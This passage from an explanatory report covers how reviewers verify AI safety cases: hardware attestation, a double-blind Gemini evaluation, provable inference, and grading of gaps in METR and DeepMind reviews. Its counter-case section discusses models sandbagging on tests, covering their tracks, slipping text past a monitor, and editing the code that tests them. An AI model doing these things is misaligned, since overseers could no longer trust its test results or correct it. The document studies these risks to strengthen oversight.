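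Quantising the model is a more serious problem for a safety case. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to precision and to how much text the model could handle at once. Their system can attest that a quantised model came from a particular full model, and they suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and cite the audit of the quantised one. But the attestation doesn't show that the two models behave alike. If a safety case depends on the model lacking an ability, testing a weaker version could miss that ability in the full model.

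Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology and operates the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. Repeating the audit makes the result more trustworthy, but it also makes the weights and the test easier to steal, because an attacker has to break only one of the enclaves.

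### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of one of its proprietary models in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the test mainly as a remedy for contamination. Evaluators normally have to either send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the prompts could end up in training data, or ask for the weights, which developers rarely share. In the pilot, each side kept its material secret from the other.

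| Party | Part in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Held the weights and inference code of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| MLCommons, a benchmark organisation | Supplied unreleased prompts for the first test |
| AVERI, an AI auditing institute | Encrypted those prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and judged them |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Supplied its own private prompts for a second test |
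| OpenMined, a non-profit | Supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange |
| Google Cloud | Supplied the machine, with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and the attestation service |

The MLCommons prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. The pilot used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

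Secret code is harder to handle than secret data because neither party can safely expose its secrets, such as the developer's weights or the evaluator's prompts, to the other's hidden program. PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each party can request a signed hash of the enclave's software and read the visible code, and nothing runs until both approve.

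The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini's code relies on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open ones would have been too much work, so some of the code could be neither inspected nor checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because that requires private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report.

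Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud operator and one of the parties verifying the enclave. The announcement says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not see them if the uninspected code did not leak them and Google ran its attestation services honestly. This still protects the prompts much better than an ordinary server would, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would not have had independent proof that the prompts were hidden.

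In a safety case, the pilot is evidence that the method works, not that Gemini is safe. Trask and colleagues give no scores and don't describe comparing the weights in the enclave with those Google serves to the public. AVERI's staff judged the outputs themselves, so the hardware's proof covers how the outputs were produced but not how they were scored. A reviewer would need separate records of the scores and how the judges reached them.

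It was still a large step from the previous attempt. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried a similar arrangement in 2024 with only public material, testing the old GPT-2 model on a five-row sample of a biology data set. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost. However, Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the largest models would need enclaves that span many machines.

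### Proving which weights produced an output

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced a reply without anyone having to trust a chip maker or cloud operator. The method works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it.

For example, suppose someone claims that two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 300 million steps. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 tests, each with a new random list. Much of a language model's work is multiplying such tables, but the checker has to see A and B, which would include weights the developer wants to keep secret.

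On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system called FlashProve that avoids this problem. It uses a zkSNARK, a compact proof that a calculation was done correctly which doesn't reveal its secret inputs. Anthropic wants to protect users against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and against attackers who tamper with a model's output. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, describes three stages:

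1. **Commitment:** Before release, the provider spends about 39 minutes on one H100 GPU computing a public code from the weights. Any change to the weights makes the code invalid, and nobody can work back from it to the weights.
2. **Proof:** For each request, the provider's GPU produces a proof of about 19 megabytes that the reply came from the committed weights. The proof involves about 2,000 rounds of a procedure called sumcheck, in which the prover has to answer random challenges about a long sum.
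3. **Verification:** Anyone with the reply and the proof can check them in 17 seconds on an ordinary home computer, without a GPU or the weights.

Anthropic tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. The amount of calculation FlashProve does depends only on the active parameters, which reduces it by more than 95%.

Proving a reply still takes far more computation than producing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is a large improvement, since *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs in February as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. But few providers would accept a 70-fold overhead on every reply, and *Anthropic’s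 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) presents the system as "intermediate progress".

A safety test needs far fewer proofs than a public service. Suppose each of the invented company's 200 practice break-ins takes 100 replies, 20,000 in all. One home computer would take about four days to check a proof of every reply. The company could instead log all the replies and give the reviewer the log's final hash. The reviewer would then choose 300 replies at random for the company to prove. If another model had produced 1% of the replies, this would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. Checking the 300 proofs would take 85 minutes. Making them would use roughly 1 to 1.4 times as much computing as the whole test, assuming the system can prove logged replies after the event.

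A proof of this kind shows which weights were tested and ties them to the outputs in the raw record. The reviewer has to trust the cryptography, chiefly a hash function called BLAKE2, and the program that checks the proofs. Claude did most of the work on FlashProve, according to 杨, but 95.2% of the published code consists of formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check mechanically. A reviewer worried about AI systems producing evidence about AI systems can therefore rely on Lean instead of Claude, provided that people have confirmed that the theorems are the right ones.

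The proof covers only the calculation. In a practice break-in, for example, it could confirm that the committed model issued a command, but not that the practice network responded as recorded in the transcript. The tools, memory and filters around the model need their own records.

Other ways to check which model produced an output take less computation but require more trust. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which a checker can compare with a fresh run. The checker needs the model's weights, so checking a closed model would require an auditor with deep access. Even with the same model, a repeat run may differ because GPUs can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Anthropic is no longer committed to cryptographic proof for its internal checks. It has built a prototype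 that checks outputs from its production systems against a specific set of weights, but it now calls the project "inference verification" because "provable inference" suggested a narrower approach than it thinks necessary.

### Valid signatures on the wrong software

People can make mistakes in building or checking an attestation, as a security audit of WhatsApp showed. Meta processed messages in enclaves so that it could offer AI features such as message summaries without being able to read the messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, that the security company Trail of Bits found before the launch.

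One fault was that the enclave loaded configuration files after taking its measurements. An insider could have used those files to run malicious code, and the attestation would still have passed every check. In a safety test, a file loaded at that point might contain the system prompt or a limit on how long the model may work. Changing either could lower a score without affecting the signature. A reviewer should ask for a list of everything the enclave loads, marked to show which items the measurements cover.

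WhatsApp's software also relied on the version number reported by the firmware when it should have used the one in the manufacturer's signed certificate, so it could have accepted old firmware with known weaknesses as up to date. The attestations contained no fresh random number from the user, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept reusing its report. A developer could similarly present an old attestation as evidence of a new test if the reviewer had not supplied a random number.

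Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the idea of enclaves, but thinks other teams are likely to make similar mistakes. It recommends negative testing, which means giving the system bad inputs to see whether it rejects them. A reviewer of a safety case can do the same by asking the developer to load the wrong snapshot or change a setting. If the attestation still passes, it doesn't cover that part of the system.

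### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation is just as valid for a badly designed test as for a good one. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark does not mean that a model is safe, only that the test has not identified critical weaknesses. Running the benchmark in an enclave doesn't change that. An attestation also wouldn't have helped the invented company if most of its practice networks had been impossible to break into, because the hardware would have correctly confirmed that the model failed.

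A developer can also choose which attestations to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the top scorer. All 27 results could have had valid attestations. To prevent this, the enclave could write to a public log before each test starts, so that a missing result would be visible. A double-blind test, which keeps the prompts private, also helps because the developer can't secretly repeat it without the evaluator's approval. The evaluator should publish how many runs it approved and for which model hashes.

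Finally, an attestation from a test covers only the model that was tested, so someone has to check that customers later use the same model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the second enclave makes this comparison for every customer. Most services don't run in such enclaves, so a reviewer has to compare the model's hash in the attestation with the one in the release record. If the service uses FlashProve or something like it, the code it publishes for the weights will not match an ordinary hash of the same files, because the two are computed differently. The developer could link the tested model to the public one by computing both the code and the hash from the same weights inside one enclave and publishing the attestation.

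## Grading a gap, reporting it and judging the repair

A reviewer usually ends a review with a long list of gaps. A few could reverse the conclusion and many are trivial, so the reviewer has to grade them before reporting them.

### How much a gap matters

A gap's grade depends on whether the conclusion needs the evidence, whether independent evidence supports the same claim, and how bad the harm would be if the claim were false.

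The reviewer can test whether the conclusion needs the evidence by removing it and checking whether the rest of the argument still supports the conclusion. METR did something similar in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had considered eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its main check for dangerous aims in the model, was sensitive enough. The argument about three of the eight relied on that assessment, so the doubt weakened it. METR rated the argument about the other five as sufficient.

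Independent evidence can make up for a gap, but there is often little of it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped evaluate.

Engineers in older industries consider how severe a harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and whether anyone could stop it once it began. Together, these factors give the system's criticality, which determines how rigorous its safety case has to be. Google DeepMind published no such analysis for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the outside reviewers made their own in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They counted losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties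 as severe harm. The model might work on products with billions of users, and scheming is hard to stop because it is covert by definition, so they concluded that criticality was high. A similar profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements.

The same gap can therefore deserve different grades. A developer that loses the transcripts of a test for rude replies can reasonably release the model and repeat the test next month, but one that loses the transcripts of a test for help with biological weapons should repeat the test before releasing the model.

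### METR's three ratings

METR rates the main claims in a risk report on three separate scales. Adequacy of information covers whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up by sharing more. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence. Agreement records whether METR itself believes the claim, based on evidence from any source.

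METR also grades each issue it finds:

- **Minor:** very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant:** creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but does not affect the key conclusion.
- **Critical:** likely to affect the key conclusion.

It found no critical issues in either of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. The table shows the updated review's ratings for three claims about the risk that the model could automate research and development (R&D).

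| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

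METR accepted the claim about the model's abilities and the conclusion about risk, but was not sure that the conclusion followed from the claim. A single overall grade would have hidden that doubt. METR could call the evidence inadequate and still accept the conclusion because it also relied on its own tests and the model's record in public use.

METR says that without that outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A gap's grade can therefore fall over time without anyone repairing it. For example, it might drop from critical on the day of release to significant three months later.

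Evidence from public use arrives after the release it would have to justify, and for a model that a company uses only internally, it never arrives. A reviewer should therefore give two verdicts, as METR did in effect, one on the developer's evidence alone and one on everything the reviewer knows.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

The reviewers of the DeepMind case recorded their doubts as defeaters and labelled each with the claim it challenged. Two of them each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Barrett and colleagues published a list of 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised against its own case. DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite these doubts, but it did not estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

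Many entries include a suggested repair. One defeater is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do severe harm, because somebody might put the information it needs in its prompt. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. Another defeater is that commercial pressure may lead the company to watch its AI less closely than the case assumes. The suggested repair is to limit the claim to settings with specified oversight, and to treat the case as void wherever that oversight is missing.

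The reviewers built three counter-cases to show how the 20 listed doubts combine. Each is a structured argument that DeepMind's safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers don't use any of them to argue that severe harm will happen.

One counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or how they would shut the model down. AI systems can also produce more output than people can realistically check. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

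Another counter-case is that tests of a product can't justify deploying it without evidence about the organisation behind it. This is partly about governance and safety culture, and partly about provenance. If a company doesn't control changes between versions, its results for one version don't carry over to the next. And if a model used inside the company can edit the code that tests it, the results may not be trustworthy at all.

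### The counter-case about evaluations

The remaining counter-case is that DeepMind was not justified in using its test results to rule out stealth and situational awareness. It has six parts:

- **Sandbagging.** A model may deliberately do badly on a test. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but used no technique to prevent it and did not work out how far it could change the results. A low score therefore gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.
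- **Narrow tests of awareness.** Because nine of the eleven tests are variations on the configuration-file task, there are really only about three distinct tests. They also take place in a single session, and would miss awareness that builds up over several.
- **Thin evidence on stealth.** Only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get prohibited text past a monitor.
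- **The limits of black-box testing.** For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can do this by testing alone.
- **Action instead of awareness.** The tests record what the model does, such as whether it edits a file. They can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it and chooses not to act.
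- **No argument for the method.** DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and did not explain why one kind of evidence was enough.

Barrett and colleagues combine these six parts so that any one of them, if strong enough, undermines DeepMind's claim. This makes a counter-case easier to build than a safety case. If each part had an independent 20% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The real figure would be lower, even with the same 20% chance for each part, because the parts overlap. For example, two of them depend on a model hiding what it can do.

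The complaints also differ in how useful they are to the developer. DeepMind could answer the ones about narrow and thin tests by writing better tests. That would not answer the complaint about black-box testing, because being 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion requires about three billion trials without a failure. This complaint may be correct, but it applies to every AI safety case that rests mainly on behavioural tests.

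The reviewers treat two of the five stealth tests somewhat inconsistently. In the counter-case they count both as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, but in their detailed weighing they treat both as barely informative either way.

A provenance gap could be a seventh part, for example if nobody could show which snapshot produced the stealth scores.

### What a review costs

The DeepMind review took six people about four person-months in total, for a single round of comments. A good part of that time went on material the reviewers thought the developer should have supplied, including a description of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm.

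Many of the main doubts came up when the team first read the case, before its six weeks of structured work. Barrett and colleagues therefore think they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further, had they been in a closer exchange with DeepMind. This would probably suit developers too, since a quick rejection with a list of what is missing is more useful to them than a thorough critique three months later.

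METR had a shared chat channel with Anthropic, and its exchanges were quicker. METR received the sabotage report on February 11, 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR had reviews of both versions ready the next day. The review on automated R&D took longer, from March 6 to publication on May 8. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so neither review could have delayed or prevented the release.

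### One gap from finding to remaining doubt

The invented company whose model completed 4 of 200 practice break-ins has a log that gives only a product name. Suppose a reviewer finds that the company was serving two snapshots, A and B, under that name throughout the tests, and later released only B. The reviewer writes this entry:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim challenged | The snapshot that customers will get completed 4 of the 200 practice break-ins |
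| Defeater (undercutting) | The log gives only the product name, which covered snapshots A and B. It does not show that any of the runs used B |
| Grade | Critical. The claim that the model cannot break into a corporate network depends on this result, and no other test supports it |
| Request | The server records that show which snapshot answered in each run. If these no longer exist, repeat the affected runs on B |

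The company replies with server records for 140 of the runs. They show that snapshot B succeeded in 3 of its 90 runs and snapshot A in 1 of its 50. The records for the other 60 runs, all failures, have expired. The company also offers to change its sentence to "versions of our model available in March completed 4 of 200 practice break-ins".

The reviewer can now calculate a rate of 3 in 90, or 3.3%, for the released snapshot. If those 90 tasks were typical of the 200, the reviewer can be 95% confident that B's true rate is below about 8.4%, well under the 20% that the company treats as dangerous. All 60 runs with expired records failed, so those records can't include any successes.

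The 90 tasks might not be typical, however. The company believes its servers assigned runs to the two snapshots at random but can't prove it, and B may have received the easier networks or the harder ones. The reviewer lowers the grade from critical to significant and records that nobody has shown how B performs on the other 110 tasks. A named manager then has to accept that remaining doubt in writing or order the missing runs. The 110 runs would take about 20 hours at 11 minutes each, so with harm this severe the company should do them.

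### Restoring the record or rewording the claim

The company's reply contains two kinds of repair. The server records restore part of the missing record, so the reviewer can now check something they couldn't before. The new sentence is true, but it only changes the claim. It gives no information about B, and the company's main claim is still about B. Accepting it as a full repair would leave the safety case as weak as before, with nothing in the text to show the weakness.

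METR's paired reviews show both kinds of repair in real reports. For automated R&D, METR dropped two issues from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer in its staff survey and to restore the missing word "modest". Both corrections are worth making because they make the published text match the survey, but neither adds evidence about Opus 4.6. The other four significant issues stayed in the review, including the survey's lack of any answer below "<50%". Rewording the report could not fix that issue, which needs a new survey or another kind of evidence.

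The updated review also gave Anthropic credit for changes it had not yet published. METR (2026) promised a further version if the final text contained anything that materially affected its opinion. Until the changes were published, a reader could rely only on the original review, because the repair had only been promised.

The two reviews on sabotage are harder to interpret. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed eight issues and raised its rating of one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims. METR lists the issues it removed but does not explain which change resolved each one. For example, it had objected that Anthropic gave no reasons for its statement that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data. Anthropic could have resolved this by adding reasons or by deleting the statement,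 but only adding reasons would have strengthened its argument.

METR's removal of one other issue probably did involve the record. Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but reported only that it had not got the model's best performance and didn't trust the results. METR wanted the performance figure as well. Anthropic told METR privately that performance was low, which satisfied METR, but Anthropic had not published this. It then added information to the revised report, and METR removed the issue completely.

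METR kept its overall verdict and its two main objections after the revision. It still thought that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Three weeks is enough time to improve a report's text but may not be enough to run new experiments.

To judge a repair, a reviewer should ask what can now be checked that could not be checked before. If nothing new can be checked, the reviewer should trace the reworded sentence up to the main claim and see whether the main claim still follows. Narrowing a claim can be an honest and complete repair, but only if the developer also narrows every claim that depends on it.

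### The paperwork objection

A developer could object that this work produces documents instead of safety. Engineers who spend a week searching for old server records have less time to improve safeguards, and a company can keep perfect records of useless tests. The Nimrod safety case shows that a large file can give false comfort. Reviews also take time, and developers are under intense commercial pressure to release their models.

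There is a lot of truth in this objection. Barrett and colleagues themselves warn that a safety case helps people understand the risks only if the organisation treats it as more than a "compliance deliverable". They want reviewers to look for evidence that the case is helping the company understand and reduce its risks. Reviewers can, for example, ask which decision the company changed because of the case. If nobody can name one, the objection is probably right about that company.

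The usual reply is that more critical claims should meet a more rigorous standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, with a baseline for all frontier AI and a higher level for the most advanced. Under a scheme like this, a developer might need only a version number and a saved score for a low-risk claim, but a complete evidence chain for a claim about mass casualties.

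This answers the objection about paperwork better than the one about delay. Most provenance takes little work to record at the time, but reconstructing it later can take much more. The invented company could have avoided the exchange about snapshots by adding one field to its log. But matching rigour to criticality means the most dangerous models get the longest reviews, and these are often the models developers most want to release quickly. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a review like theirs could be much faster, or should start earlier in development.

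The depth of a review doesn't always match the stakes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, although the section covered one of the report's most serious subjects. They expect future work to be done on different terms.

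Some delay seems reasonable when the risks are severe. A four-week review that can run alongside the developer's final tests may not delay the release at all. If the review finds a critical gap, the resulting delay is a benefit.

### Do developers respond?

Grading gaps achieves little if developers ignore the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

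For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but had taken binding action in only one case.

Developers probably ignored fewer than the 154 warnings that make up the 86%. A company counted as responding only if it publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not responding. The true share of ignored findings is therefore probably lower, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much lower. The lack of a public record connecting the finding to the repair is itself a provenance gap.

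Developers could close much of it with little effort by publishing a dated answer to each finding, stating what they changed or why they changed nothing. Reviewers can help by numbering the issues they publish and later reporting the status of each, as METR's paired reviews partly do. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the Belfer Center researchers recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.
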